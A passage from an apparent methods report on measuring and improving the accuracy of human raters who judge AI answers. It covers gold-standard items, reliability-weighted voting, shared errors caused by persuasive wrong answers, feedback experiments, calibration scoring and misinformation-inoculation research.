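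The mix of items matters as much as their number. Suppose a ten-item quiz has eight correct answers and two wrong ones. A rater who approves everything scores 8 out of 10 and passes. With five of each, the same rater scores 5 and fails, but the organiser still has only five wrong answers for estimating the rater's false approval rate. Even 40 items, half of them wrong, leave considerable uncertainty. A rater who approves 40% of wrong answers will approve 8 of the 20 on average, and one who approves 25% will approve 5. Either number can easily vary by two in any one quiz, so the less accurate rater will sometimes score better.

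A ten-item quiz can screen out people who guess or have misunderstood the task, but it can't reliably show whether a particular person has become better at resisting persuasive errors.

### How many checks to include during the work

Every known-answer item takes the place of an item the organiser needs a verdict on. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance between the two for tasks where people estimate a number, such as a price. In their simplest model, each person's estimate equals the true value plus a personal bias plus random noise. The organiser measures the bias on known-answer items and subtracts it from the person's other estimates.

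If r people judge each ordinary item and each person also judges k known-answer items, the average squared error after this correction is

(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. More known-answer items shrink the second factor, because they give a better measure of the bias. But if each person can judge only ℓ items in all, more checks also mean fewer verdicts on the ordinary items, so r falls and the first factor grows. The best compromise is roughly k = √ℓ.

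For someone judging 100 items, this means about ten checks. The formula then gives an error about 22% higher than if the organiser knew everyone's bias in advance and needed no checks. With one check, or with 50, the error is roughly double what it would be without that need. When people also differ in how noisy their estimates are, the best number of checks rises to about √(3ℓ), where ℓ is the number of items each person judges, or 17 in 100.

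Liu and colleagues also studied a method that scores people on all their work, by comparing their estimates with other people's as well as with the known answers. It needs only about ℓ/√n known-answer items per person, where ℓ is the number of items each person judges and n is the total number of ordinary items. With 100 items per person and 10,000 in total, one known-answer item per person is enough. This holds only if the statistical model fits. When they simulated people with personal biases but used a model that ignored bias, the best number of known-answer items rose to almost half of each person's work, and the method did worse than the simpler one.

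These results are for numerical estimates, so √ℓ is only a rough guide when people judge answers as right or wrong. They also concern the accuracy of the combined answer. Ten checks may be enough to improve a group's average but still far too few to decide whether to dismiss someone, as the quiz table shows.

### Weighting votes by reliability

Instead of removing weaker raters, an organiser can give their votes less weight. Suppose that several raters judge an answer independently, that half of all answers are right, and that a rater with accuracy p is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. An approval from this rater multiplies the odds that the answer is right by p/(1 − p), and a rejection divides the odds by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote should have the weight

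ln(p / (1 − p)).

The organiser adds the weights of the raters who approve, subtracts the weights of those who reject, and accepts the answer if the total is above zero.

A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because their votes carry no information. The weight is 0.85 at 70% accuracy and 2.20 at 90%. One 90% accurate rater outweighs two 70% accurate raters who disagree with them (1.69 together), but not three (2.54). Le and colleagues report that, on a film-categorising task, Ipeirotis raised accuracy from 95% to 99.8% by weighting workers according to their errors on known-answer items.

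But weights based on short quizzes are unreliable. A score of 8 out of 10 gives a weight of 1.39 and a score of 9 gives 2.20, although luck could easily account for the difference. A perfect score gives an infinite weight, which would let one rater overrule everybody else. A common fix is to add an imaginary correct verdict and mistake to each rater's record, which reduces the weight for 10 out of 10 to 2.40.

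Approvals and rejections may also deserve different weights. If a rater approves 90% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, their approval is weak evidence, with a weight of ln(0.90/0.65), or 0.33. Their rejection has a weight of ln(0.35/0.10), or 1.25, nearly four times as much. Rejections from raters who often approve wrong answers can therefore still be useful, and the organiser loses that information by giving both kinds of vote the same weight.

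### Estimating reliability without known answers

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate raters' reliability without an answer key. They treat the correct verdicts and the raters' error rates as two sets of unknowns, and use each to improve the estimate of the other. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give every answer a provisional probability of being right, for example the share of raters who approved it.
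2. Treat those probabilities as true and estimate two rates for each rater: the share of right answers the rater approves, α, and the share of wrong answers the rater approves, β. An answer with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a right answer and 0.2 of a wrong one.
3. Estimate the overall share of right answers, π, as the average of the probabilities.
4. Recalculate the odds that each answer is right. Start with π/(1 − π), multiply by α/β for each rater who approved, and multiply by (1 − α)/(1 − β) for each rater who rejected.
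5. Turn the odds back into probabilities and repeat from step 2 until the figures stop changing.

The method gives more weight to raters who usually agree with the emerging consensus and less to those who vote at random. It also works with more than two possible verdicts. Each rater then has a table, called a confusion matrix, with the probability of giving each verdict for each true answer.

Liu and colleagues cite research in which reliability scores from methods of this kind were almost as accurate as scores based on a full answer key. But Jin and colleagues note that the Dawid–Skene model does badly when each rater has judged only a few items, because there is too little data to estimate error rates. Later versions deal with this by grouping similar raters or adding some known-answer items to anchor the estimates.

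### When most raters make the same mistake

Both ways of combining votes assume that raters' mistakes mostly cancel out. Many do, such as lapses of attention, because different people lose concentration on different items. But a persuasive wrong answer pushes everyone who reads it toward the same mistake.

Suppose that five raters judge a wrong answer independently, and that each has a 65% chance of approving it, about the same as the rate in one of Wen's reading set-ups. The probability that at least three approve is

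10(0.65³)(0.35²) + 5(0.65⁴)(0.35) + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.76.

So the majority does worse than a single rater. With 15 raters, the chance of a wrong majority rises to about 89%. Extra raters help only when each is more likely than not to judge the answer correctly.

The 76% figure also holds only if every wrong answer is equally convincing. If half of the wrong answers fool 95% of raters and the other half fool 35%, wrong answers still fool 65% of raters on average. A majority of five then approves almost all of the convincing half and about 24% of the rest, or 62% overall. More raters would catch more of the unconvincing errors but almost none of the convincing ones.

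The Dawid–Skene method can make matters worse by underrating the only rater who is right. In a set of 100 answers, for example, 70 might be right, 10 obviously wrong and 20 wrong but persuasive. Four ordinary raters judge everything correctly except the 20 persuasive errors, which they accept. A fifth rater checks carefully and makes no mistakes. The majority verdict is then "right" for 90 answers, including the 20 persuasive errors. Measured against that verdict, the ordinary raters seem to be 100% accurate and the careful one only 80%, when their true accuracies are 80% and 100%. Repeating the method's steps does not correct this, because the four ordinary raters still agree with one another.

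Filtering by agreement has the same problem. *HelpSteer3-Preference* keeps the three closest judgments. If four raters favour a persuasive wrong answer and one prefers the correct alternative, a rule like this will discard the vote of the rater who noticed the mistake.

Some models also estimate how difficult each item is, but this does not necessarily solve the problem. In GLAD, one of the models that Jin and colleagues review, the probability of a correct verdict is

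1 / (1 + exp(−e / exp(d))),

where e is the rater's ability and d is the item's difficulty. As the difficulty rises, a competent rater's chance of being right falls towards 50%, but it never goes below that. The model allows for items on which good raters have to guess. It has no room for an answer that leads most of them to the wrong verdict.

Known answers can reveal a mistake that everyone shares. Liu and colleagues asked 155 students to estimate the prices of 80 household products, and all of them tended to guess too low. The researchers could detect this only by comparing the estimates with the real prices, not with one another. In the example of the 100 answers, a set of known-answer items with the same share of persuasive errors would show that the ordinary raters approve two thirds of wrong answers and the careful one approves none. The organiser could then give more weight to the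 careful rater's rejections. If the set contained only obvious errors, all five raters would get full marks, and the four ordinary raters would still outvote the careful one.

Even with good known-answer items, the weights can mislead, because the formula treats each vote as separate evidence. Suppose four raters each approve 95% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Four approvals then multiply the odds that an answer is right by (0.95/0.65)⁴, or about 4.6. But if the same invented statistic persuaded all four, their approvals are closer to one piece of evidence, and the odds should rise by a factor of only about 1.5. So when one rater points to a specific error, the organiser should pass the answer to someone with more time to check the objection, rather than let the total settle the case.

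### Finding known answers to hard questions

The most useful known-answer items are wrong answers that fool raters under normal working conditions. To build them, the organiser has to be more certain of the verdict than the raters can be, usually by having more time or information, or by controlling how the mistake was introduced.

The simplest way to build a known-answer item is to plant an error. An expert takes a correct answer and changes one step, so the organiser knows that the answer is wrong and where. *Play Favorites* (2025) used a basic version, in which the researchers wrote responses meant to deserve low ratings on particular qualities. To make an item harder, the expert has to make the later steps follow from the planted error. If the expert changes a number halfway through a calculation and leaves the rest alone, the answer contradicts itself and raters can spot the mistake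 without checking anything. The expert should also make harmless edits to some correct answers, or raters may learn to look for signs of editing instead of mistakes.

Planted errors may not resemble the ones that AI models make. The organiser can avoid this problem by collecting wrong answers that models actually gave to questions with an objective test. Wen's programming task, which had official tests, worked this way. Programs that raters approved but that fail such tests are especially useful because they have already misled people.

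Many questions have no such test. For those, experts can go through an answer line by line, mark the first flaw and explain it. The explanation matters because a rater can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. A rater who rejects a flawed proof because of its clumsy notation gets the same mark as one who noticed that the proof omits a case, unless the organiser also asks where the mistake is and compares the reply with the expert's note.

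Experts can also determine whether an answer is correct by working without a time limit. Unlike Wen's raters, a person writing the answer key can read the whole passage twice and look up whatever is unclear. But experts can be persuaded too, so they should work out their own answer before they read the AI's argument.

One expert is rarely enough to produce a reliable answer key. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians judged whether AI models' medical answers in Japanese met specific criteria. Their agreement was 0.756 on a balanced F1 score, where 1 is perfect. After the project had resolved the disagreements, the final key scored 0.858 against one physician and 0.898 against the other, so a key based on either physician alone would have contained many verdicts that the review overturned. Two experts should therefore judge each item separately and then discuss their differences. Items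 on which they still disagree can be useful for discussion in a course, but raters should not lose marks over them.

### Faulty items and how to fix them

Many known-answer items are too easy to catch anyone except people who are not reading. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave 424 people with experience evaluating AI models simple factual questions and instructions at intervals during the study, and only four failed. In the final data of *Play Favorites*, annotators got more than 97% of the attention checks right, but that figure is inflated because the project had removed those who failed repeatedly.

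Results like these suggest that raters are making an effort, but they don't distinguish good raters from mediocre ones. If everyone scores 97% before a course, an organiser can't see any improvement afterwards. Organisers can address this by trying items out on a few raters first and keeping some that competent people miss. Easy items are still worth including to detect carelessness, as long as the organiser reports scores on easy and hard items separately.

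Mistakes in the answer key lower good raters' scores more than poor raters' scores. Suppose one in ten of its answers is wrong. A 90% accurate rater then matches the key only 82% of the time, and their chance of scoring at least 8 out of 10 drops from 93% to 74%. For a 70% accurate rater, that chance drops from 38% to 28%.

Searching for hard items makes this problem worse. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 items, 50 have a wrong key. Good raters correctly disagree with the key on 90% of those 50 and mistakenly disagree with it on 10% of the other 950. An organiser who keeps only the items that raters "miss" ends up with 45 wrong keys and 95 correct ones, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 32%.

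Appen lets workers contest a question, and advises customers to review questions that many people contest or get wrong. After a correction, the system updates all affected scores, and people who failed because of the faulty question can return to work. This process is sensible, but raters also often miss excellent questions built around persuasive errors. Deleting every question with a high miss rate would leave only the easy ones. A frequently missed question is worth keeping if a second expert, who hasn't seen the answer key, reaches the same verdict and can support it by pointing to a line in the source or a test that the AI answer fails.

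Keys can also be too forgiving. *Play Favorites* collected three expert ratings for each item in a smaller set and counted any rating from the lowest to the highest as accurate. If the experts gave an item 2, 4 and 5, any score from 2 to 5 was correct. Under this rule, the items that divide the experts most are the easiest for raters to get right. Where taste is involved, a strict key may fail qualified raters. The artists behind the key for *HPSv3* reached an 80% rate of convergence. If this means that a typical artist matches the key on 80% of pairs, more than a third of the artists would fail the project's own test, which requires at least 16 correct answers out of 20.

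**Known-answer items can mislead when an unrealistic share of them are wrong answers**, because raters learn from these items how often to expect a mistake and adjust their threshold to match. For example, if the baseline rater from the earlier discussion of signal detection (d′ of 1.10) wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the best threshold has them approve 29% of wrong answers when half of all answers are wrong, and 93% when only a tenth are. The rater's discernment is the same in both cases, but when most answers are right, the rater makes fewer mistakes by nearly always approving.

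To test how the mix of known answers affects workers, Le and colleagues randomly assigned them to five versions of the search task. "Not Matching" was the correct label for between 8% and 84% of the known-answer items, depending on the version. It was correct for about 83% of the ordinary items used to test accuracy. As the share among the known-answer items rose towards that level, workers' average accuracy increased from 69% to 79%. But a worker who labelled everything "Not Matching" would have scored about 83%, so part of this gain probably came from workers learning to favour the common label.

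When the researchers combined the workers' verdicts by majority vote, the best result, 87.7%, came from the version with nearly equal numbers of "Matching" and "Not Matching" items. The version closest to the true mix reached 85%, probably because workers who had learned to expect "Not Matching" all made the same kind of mistake, which voting can't correct. The difference needs confirming because it is small and the two groups had only 25 and 17 workers who passed the quiz. The workers may also have brought expectations from earlier versions of the task, in which about 80% of items were "Matching".

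An even mix of right and wrong AI answers suits a quiz or a course, where the organiser needs enough wrong answers to measure how often raters approve them. During ordinary work, a mix very different from the real one can mislead raters. If 10% of ordinary answers are wrong, and 20% of all items are checks of which half are wrong, raters will see wrong answers 18% of the time instead of 10%. An organiser who wants raters to be stricter than the true share of wrong answers would suggest can tell them so and pay more for catching a wrong answer than for approving a right one.

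If the same few known-answer items keep coming up, raters can remember the answers, and their scores no longer reflect how well they judge new items.

When raters let a language model answer for them, their scores reflect the model's judgment instead of their own.

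## Does feedback on past mistakes make raters better?

Organisers can score raters by their mistakes on known-answer items and use the scores to decide who stays. They can also teach raters by showing them each mistake, with the correct verdict and the reason for it. Many platforms do both at once, so a rise in average accuracy doesn't show that anyone has learned. If five raters are 90% accurate and five are 70% accurate, dismissing three of the weaker ones raises the group's average from 80% to 84%, even though no rater has improved.

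Even when feedback changes people's behaviour, they may not have learned to spot errors. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI assistant that was always wrong persuaded people much less often when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. They may only have learned that this assistant was unreliable. Raters usually judge a mixture of right and wrong answers from the same model, so distrusting the model doesn't help them tell which answers are right.

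### Feedback during an image-labelling job

In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tested feedback on a task for Amazon, where most of them worked. They used "visible gold", meaning known-answer items that show workers the correct answer after they submit their own. Workers on Mechanical Turk drew a box around every human face in a photograph. The 140 photographs had between 1 and 14 faces each. All of the workers had already qualified for this type of task, and their instructions included three correctly labelled examples.

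The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. A perfect match scored 100 and a missed face scored 0. They averaged the scores across all the faces.

Workers were less accurate on crowded photographs, where they missed more faces and spent less time on each box. Pay may have contributed, since workers in the baseline group earned $0.16 for any photograph with one to seven faces and $0.44 for any with eight to fourteen. The researchers tried several common remedies, each with a separate pool of workers.

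| Method | Average accuracy score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.7 |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Low basic pay, with a bonus for each correctly labelled face | 59.5 |
| Splitting photographs into small tasks, using the answer key to mark the faces | 67.5 |
| Splitting photographs into small tasks, with other workers marking the faces | 71.7 |
| Several workers in turn adding to or correcting the same photograph | 55.6 |
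| Feedback on one task in five | 75.5 |

Only the feedback significantly improved accuracy. The other methods all scored below the baseline, all but one of them significantly. When pay depended on the number of faces, workers chose the best-paid photographs first. The researchers suspect that the bonus failed because workers did not want to put in effort for money they might not receive.

Workers could not tell in advance which photographs were checks. After submitting a check, they saw how many faces they had missed, how many of their boxes matched no face, how accurate each remaining box was, and the correct boxes drawn beside their own. They spent slightly less time per photograph than the baseline group (168 seconds versus 183), so longer working time does not explain the gain.

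The researchers then varied the timing. Giving all the feedback at the start produced the same average score as spreading it out (75.5), but those workers became less accurate over time, like the baseline group, while accuracy stayed steady among workers who kept getting feedback. A third schedule gave frequent feedback early on and then reduced it to one task in 20. Workers on this schedule averaged 75.7, and it needed 11 checks in the first 100 tasks, compared with 20 for the regular schedule. Offering a bonus for good work instead of a warning about poor work made no significant difference.

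The final version scored 79.3, 5.6 points (about 7.5%) above the baseline. Most of the improvement was on the photographs with the most faces. This version kept the early-heavy schedule and added bonuses for reaching set levels of accuracy, a banner with the worker's current average, and an extra check after each failed one. Workers who failed three checks in a row and had a low average could not continue.

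Basic feedback therefore accounts for about a third of the total gain, or 1.8 points. The rest came after the researchers added rewards, penalties and more practice, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Even the basic version warned workers that they could lose access to future tasks, though nobody lost it, and many people left after a few photographs. Hettiachchi and colleagues welcomed these departures as a sign that the checks had put off some workers, but part of the 1.8 points may therefore have come from which workers stayed rather than from workers improving.

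The small gains are also less certain than the significance tests suggest, because the tests counted pieces of work rather than workers, and some workers did far more than others. The accuracy score was incomplete too, because drawing a box where there was no face did not lower it. This is like measuring how often raters approve wrong answers without measuring how often they reject right ones.

### How far do faces resemble arguments?

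Rating a long AI answer resembles this task in some ways. A rater may have to find one false claim among a dozen true ones, much as a worker has to find a small face in a crowd. Hettiachchi and colleagues make a similar comparison to rating a product from its description, where people must search the text for evidence before they can score it. In both jobs, people can't know how much work an item needs until they have searched it. Their attention can fade before they finish, and regular feedback may encourage them to keep looking.

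But the workers in the Amazon study already knew what a face looks like. They had to learn how carefully to search and how tightly to draw the box, and a missed face is obvious once someone points it out. A rater who is shown a flaw in an argument may not see it without first understanding the subject. A persuasive answer also gives the rater reasons to accept its mistake, which doesn't happen when someone searches a photograph for faces.

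The study is therefore better evidence that feedback keeps people careful than that it improves their judgment. Wen's raters already spent all their available time reading, so reminders to take care would probably help them less. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gadiraju and colleagues with tasks closer to rating, including detecting spam and judging a text's sentiment. Training through known-answer items, either before the job or in response to mistakes during it, improved performance by 5%. But the tasks did not involve arguments written to defend wrong answers.

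### When feedback makes people worse

Research on feedback covers far more than rating, and the results vary widely. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996), a meta-analysis of 607 effects, found that feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, this would put the average person who received feedback ahead of about 66% of people who did not. But feedback lowered performance in more than a third of cases (38%, according to the textbook *Performance Management*).

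Sampling error could not explain the negative effects. The difference between praise and criticism could not explain them either, since Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that news of success and news of failure had different effects on average. What people pay attention to after feedback may matter more. According to *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, feedback is likely to produce large gains when the task is familiar and the feedback helps people learn, directing their attention to the gap between their work and the standard rather than to themselves.

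For example, a message such as "You are in the bottom 20% of raters" can worry a rater without showing them what to do differently. "The passage gives the date as 1921, and the answer says 1912" shows the rater which check they missed. The banner in the Amazon study was closer to the first message, yet accuracy rose. Workers also saw detailed corrections, and the banner showed how close they were to a bonus, so it may have motivated them without teaching them anything.

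Organisers who don't tell raters about their mistakes have little reason to stay silent for fear that constant correction will discourage them. *The effect of negative feedback on motivation*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies, found that negative feedback lowered people's interest in the task and their sense of competence compared with positive feedback. The effect was much smaller when the comparison was with neutral feedback or none.

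The 38% figure means an organiser can't assume a new feedback system helps, and should compare raters who receive it with raters who don't. The figure doesn't predict how often feedback would harm people who grade AI answers, because the meta-analysis covers many kinds of task.

### Individual feedback to examiners

Marking language tests and school essays is much closer to grading AI answers. Markers apply a written standard to a text, and fluent writing can make a weak text look better than it is.

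Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, randomly assigned 93 people with no rating experience to receive individual feedback once, twice or never. Both feedback groups became less likely to mark everyone too harshly or too generously. Feedback also reduced "misfit", a measure of how erratic a rater's scores are relative to a statistical model's predictions, and two rounds reduced it more than one.

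Harshness and generosity correspond to the rater's threshold, so correcting them may leave discernment unchanged. The improvement in misfit is more encouraging, because a less erratic rater may be distinguishing good work from bad more reliably. But a rater who consistently applies a mistaken standard can also have low misfit. People who had received feedback twice kept their improvement in harshness or generosity, while people who had received it once kept their improvement in misfit.

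*Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) reports two experiments in which newly trained raters received feedback on about a quarter of the responses, immediately after scoring each one. The feedback included either a written explanation of the correct score or a structured form listing the response's strengths and weaknesses. It made raters more accurate than a control group without feedback, and the form worked at least as well as the written explanation. This is better evidence of learning than the Amazon result, because the work required judgment and the experiments measured accuracy more directly.

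It is less clear whether experienced examiners benefit. For *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners*, Sykes, Novaković and colleagues (2009) recruited 33 people who had already marked an English exam for the GCSE, a national school qualification in England. Over five days, each examiner marked the same 100 answers to one question, in batches of 20. Two senior examiners had agreed on a reference mark for each answer.

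Some examiners received graphs showing how far their marks were above or below the reference marks. Others received graphs showing where they had departed from their own usual level of strictness. Consistency is useful to exam boards because if an examiner is always two marks too harsh, the board can add two marks to each of that examiner's scripts. For each type of feedback, one group received it once and the other received it after three successive batches.

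Three rounds of feedback did not make marking more accurate than one, and neither type of graph worked better than the other. Every group received feedback, so the experiment can't show whether feedback helped. Each group had only seven to nine examiners, too few to detect a modest difference. The feedback also arrived the morning after the marking and showed the size of each error without explaining it. An examiner who had given an essay 22 out of 30 could learn that the reference mark was 18, but not which weakness they had missed.

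Repeated feedback can also make marking less stable. Sykes and colleagues cite earlier research in which examiners overcompensated, going from severe to lenient or the reverse. Similarly, raters of AI answers who learn that they approved three wrong answers might reject the next few doubtful ones, then relax again when the organiser points out their false rejections. Their threshold for approval would keep changing without them getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

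Other studies of examiners suggest further limits. *Evaluating rater responses to an online training program for L2 writing assessment* (Elder, Barkhuizen and colleagues, 2007) found that raters differed considerably in how much they responded to the training, although an earlier study by the same team had reported positive results. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001), team leaders received information about raters' strictness and passed it on to the raters, who drifted towards the average level of strictness. That makes scores fairer, because they depend less on which examiner a candidate gets, but it makes them more accurate only if the average is close to the correct standard.

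Feedback has had its best results with new raters, as frame-of-reference training did. Experienced examiners may already have corrected the mistakes that simple feedback can reveal.

### Feedback on confidence

Organisers can also give raters calibration training, in which raters attach a probability to each verdict and later see how often they were right at each level of confidence. When a rater reports being 90% sure, the verdict should be right about nine times in ten.

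The Brier score measures how close these probabilities come to what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(cᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where n is the number of verdicts, cᵢ is the rater's confidence in verdict i as a fraction, and oᵢ is 1 if that verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a rater says 90% on ten verdicts and six are right. Each right verdict adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The score is

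(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33.

If the rater had said 60% each time, the score would have been

(6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25, so the overconfident rater does worse than a person whose confidence carries no information. Ten verdicts are too few to estimate this rater's accuracy precisely, but they are enough to suggest overconfidence, because a rater who was right 90% of the time would get six or fewer right in only about 1% of batches of ten.

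When a rater gives the same confidence c to every verdict and a share p of them is right, the Brier score equals

(c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the penalty for poor calibration. In the example it is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, and the rater removes it by saying 60% instead of 90%. The second term, 0.24, stays the same because the rater still gets the same four of the ten verdicts wrong.

Better calibration therefore doesn't always mean better discernment. Suppose a rater who estimates the probability that each answer is correct learns to say 70% wherever they used to say 90%, and 55% wherever they used to say 60%. Their new probabilities may match reality more closely, but they rank the answers in the same order. The area under the ROC curve depends only on that order, so it doesn't change.

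A rater can also be well calibrated without helping the organiser decide which verdicts to trust. Suppose two raters each get 12 of 20 verdicts right. The first reports 60% confidence every time. The second reports 100% on four verdicts, all of them right, and 50% on the other 16, of which eight are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a Brier score of 0.20 and the first 0.24, where lower is better. The organiser can accept the second rater's four certain verdicts and send the other 16 to someone else, but can't tell which of the first rater's verdicts to recheck.

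Calibration is still worth teaching if the organiser plans to use raters' confidence. The weighting formula for combining votes gives a verdict that is 90% likely to be right a weight of 2.20, and one that is 60% likely to be right a weight of 0.41. If a rater claims 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, using their stated confidence gives their votes more than five times the weight they should have. Persuasive errors make this worse, because a well-argued wrong answer can increase a rater's confidence as well as lead them to approve it.

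Raters also need a reason to report their confidence honestly. Under the pay scheme in Wen's programming task, a rater with a 50% chance of being right would make $5 on average by claiming full confidence but only $2 by answering "unsure". The Brier score, where lower is better, avoids this problem because raters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The same rater would expect a score of 0.50 by claiming certainty and 0.25 by saying 50%.

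### Showing people that they have been fooled

Some raters may ignore training about persuasion because they think persuasion works only on other people. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues found in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002) that people resisted deceptive advertisements better after seeing that they had been fooled themselves.

An organiser could do something similar at the start of a course. Raters would judge several AI answers, including a wrong one that most people accept, and then see their own approval next to the evidence that the answer is wrong. This is more direct than telling them that people in general are easily persuaded. It may also make them more willing to learn a checking procedure that takes time.

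The advertising result is about resistance to persuasion, not accuracy in grading, and applying it to raters carries a risk. Telling raters they were fooled directs their attention to themselves, which Kluger and DeNisi advise against in their analysis. The organiser can reduce that risk by moving quickly from the mistake to the step that would have prevented it. The exercise should also include correct answers that raters wrongly reject. If every mistake it reveals is a false approval, raters may simply conclude that they should approve fewer answers.

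### What raters need from feedback

*Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites Knoch (2011) for the advice that feedback should come immediately after rating. This makes sense because raters can still remember why they reached their verdict and compare that reason with the correction. Attali's successful feedback was immediate and Sykes's came the next day, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the delay. Feedback should also continue throughout the job, since the Amazon workers who received it only at the start became less accurate over time. More frequent feedback at the start gives new raters more practice without using up as many later tasks.

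For an AI answer, a short explanation like Attali's could identify the claim the answer depends on, what the source says about it, and the check that would have revealed the mistake. Correct answers need explanations too, so that raters learn what adequate support looks like. The explanation should show every step to the verdict, not only the one the rater got wrong, which may be all that Doroudi's try-first workers looked for.

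Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest letting workers revise their answers after they see the feedback, which their own system did not allow. A rater could then return to the passage, find the line that contradicts the AI's answer and correct their verdict. The revision would also show the organiser whether the rater had understood the explanation.

In the experiment *Rater training*, practice ratings helped more when raters received feedback. But if every practice item contains an invented statistic, raters may learn to look only for those. The items should include other faults, such as a quotation taken out of context or a proof that omits a case, and correct answers that look suspicious. Organisers also need to decide how many false approvals and how many false rejections to correct. A rater who hears only about false approvals will tend to become stricter, even if the items are balanced.

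Teaching items need a correct answer key. If the key is wrong on a hidden check, a good rater loses a mark. On a teaching item, the rater also reads an argument for the wrong verdict and may apply it to later answers. Visible feedback does let raters object to a wrong key, which they can't do if they never see it.

Attali's system keeps costs down by building the key from other raters' scores and explanations. This may work well for ordinary essays, but it is risky for persuasive AI errors because the same argument can mislead most of the group. The system would then teach the few raters who had noticed the mistake to approve it. These items need a key from an objective test or from experts who worked out the answer independently.

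Teaching items also lose their value as tests once raters have seen the answers. Workers can recognise the items, and Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that they can use browser plug-ins to alert one another. The organiser therefore needs a separate set of items, whose answers raters never see, to test whether they can apply the lesson to an unfamiliar mistake.

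## Does inoculation sharpen judgment or only make people suspicious?

Inoculation is meant to prepare raters for manipulation before they encounter it, whereas feedback corrects them after they have made a mistake. Psychologists have mostly tested inoculation on news headlines and social media posts. In many of these experiments, people trusted false items less afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether they had become better judges or had started to distrust everything.

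### A vaccine against arguments

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He proposed that a weakened argument could prepare people for a stronger one, just as some vaccines use a weakened virus to prepare the immune system for the real one. His method combines a warning, which gives people a reason to defend their beliefs, with a refuted example, which shows them how.

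For instance, someone who thinks vaccines are safe might read a warning that campaigners will try to change their mind, followed by a weak argument against vaccines and an explanation of its flaw. In theory, this should make it easier for them to resist stronger arguments. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, treat the refuted example as essential. They classify a warning or a list of tips as prebunking, but count it as inoculation only if it includes a weakened version of the falsehood or of the technique behind it.

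McGuire wanted to protect beliefs that people already held, so he counted an inoculation as successful if an attack failed to change their minds. Raters, by contrast, often have no opinion about a question before they read the answer, and they should accept a good argument as readily as they reject a bad one. Inoculation therefore helps them only if it makes them resist bad arguments but not good ones.

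Issue-based inoculation refutes particular claims, such as the claim that scientists disagree about the causes of climate change. Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognise a method of manipulation, such as a false choice between two options or an attack on an opponent's character, whatever the topic. Researchers have moved towards techniques in recent years because one lesson might protect people against many claims, including new ones. But recognising a manipulative technique only gives people a sign that a claim may be false, whereas refuting the claim addresses it directly.

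Inoculation can also be passive or active. In the passive form, people read a refutation someone else wrote. In the active form, they come up with their own. Researchers often use "active" loosely. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, counted videos as active because they thought viewers were likely to respond in their heads. But watching a video takes much less effort than writing a rebuttal.

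### The game Bad News

Much of the dispute concerns Bad News, a browser game by the psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden. The player takes the role of a "fake news tycoon" who sets up a news site and tries to attract followers. Each of the six levels teaches a technique:

- impersonating others through fake accounts
- stirring up negative emotions
- setting groups of people against each other
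- spreading conspiracy theories
- discrediting opponents
- trolling, which means provoking people to get attention and outrage

Players choose what to publish and gain points and followers when a choice works, for example when the mainstream media pick up a fake story. The made-up posts are the weakened dose. Producing manipulation in a safe setting is supposed to make players better at recognising it elsewhere.

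Researchers measure the effect by asking people to rate headlines or posts before and after the game, typically from 1 (very unreliable) to 7 (very reliable). Many experiments also have a control group that plays Tetris or does nothing. In early studies, players rated misleading posts as less reliable after the game, and the researchers took this as evidence that the game worked. But players would also give misleading posts lower ratings if the game had made them distrust posts in general.

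### The challenge from signal detection

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. They used ROC curves, which separate discernment from a general tendency to answer "true" or "false".

A seven-point scale provides several thresholds, each of which gives one point on the curve. The researcher first counts only a rating of 1 as a rejection and calculates the shares of false and true headlines that people rejected. Next, ratings of 1 and 2 both count as rejections, then 1 to 3, and so on up to 1 to 6. If a game makes people rate every headline lower, the points slide along the existing curve. If it improves discernment, the whole curve moves, because people reject more false headlines for any given share of true headlines rejected.

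When the true and false headlines were comparable, players were more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling true from false. Comparable headlines matter because if all the false ones are sensational and all the true ones are dull, a player can do well by rejecting anything sensational.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham caution that this pattern has two possible explanations. Players may demand more evidence before they believe a headline, or every headline may now seem less credible to them. Either way, they reject more true information. An inoculation opens with a warning, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information reduced belief in both true and false headlines.

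The reanalysis covers only two games, and the researchers did not register their plan in advance. But their criticism of the method is sound.

### Adding known answers and feedback

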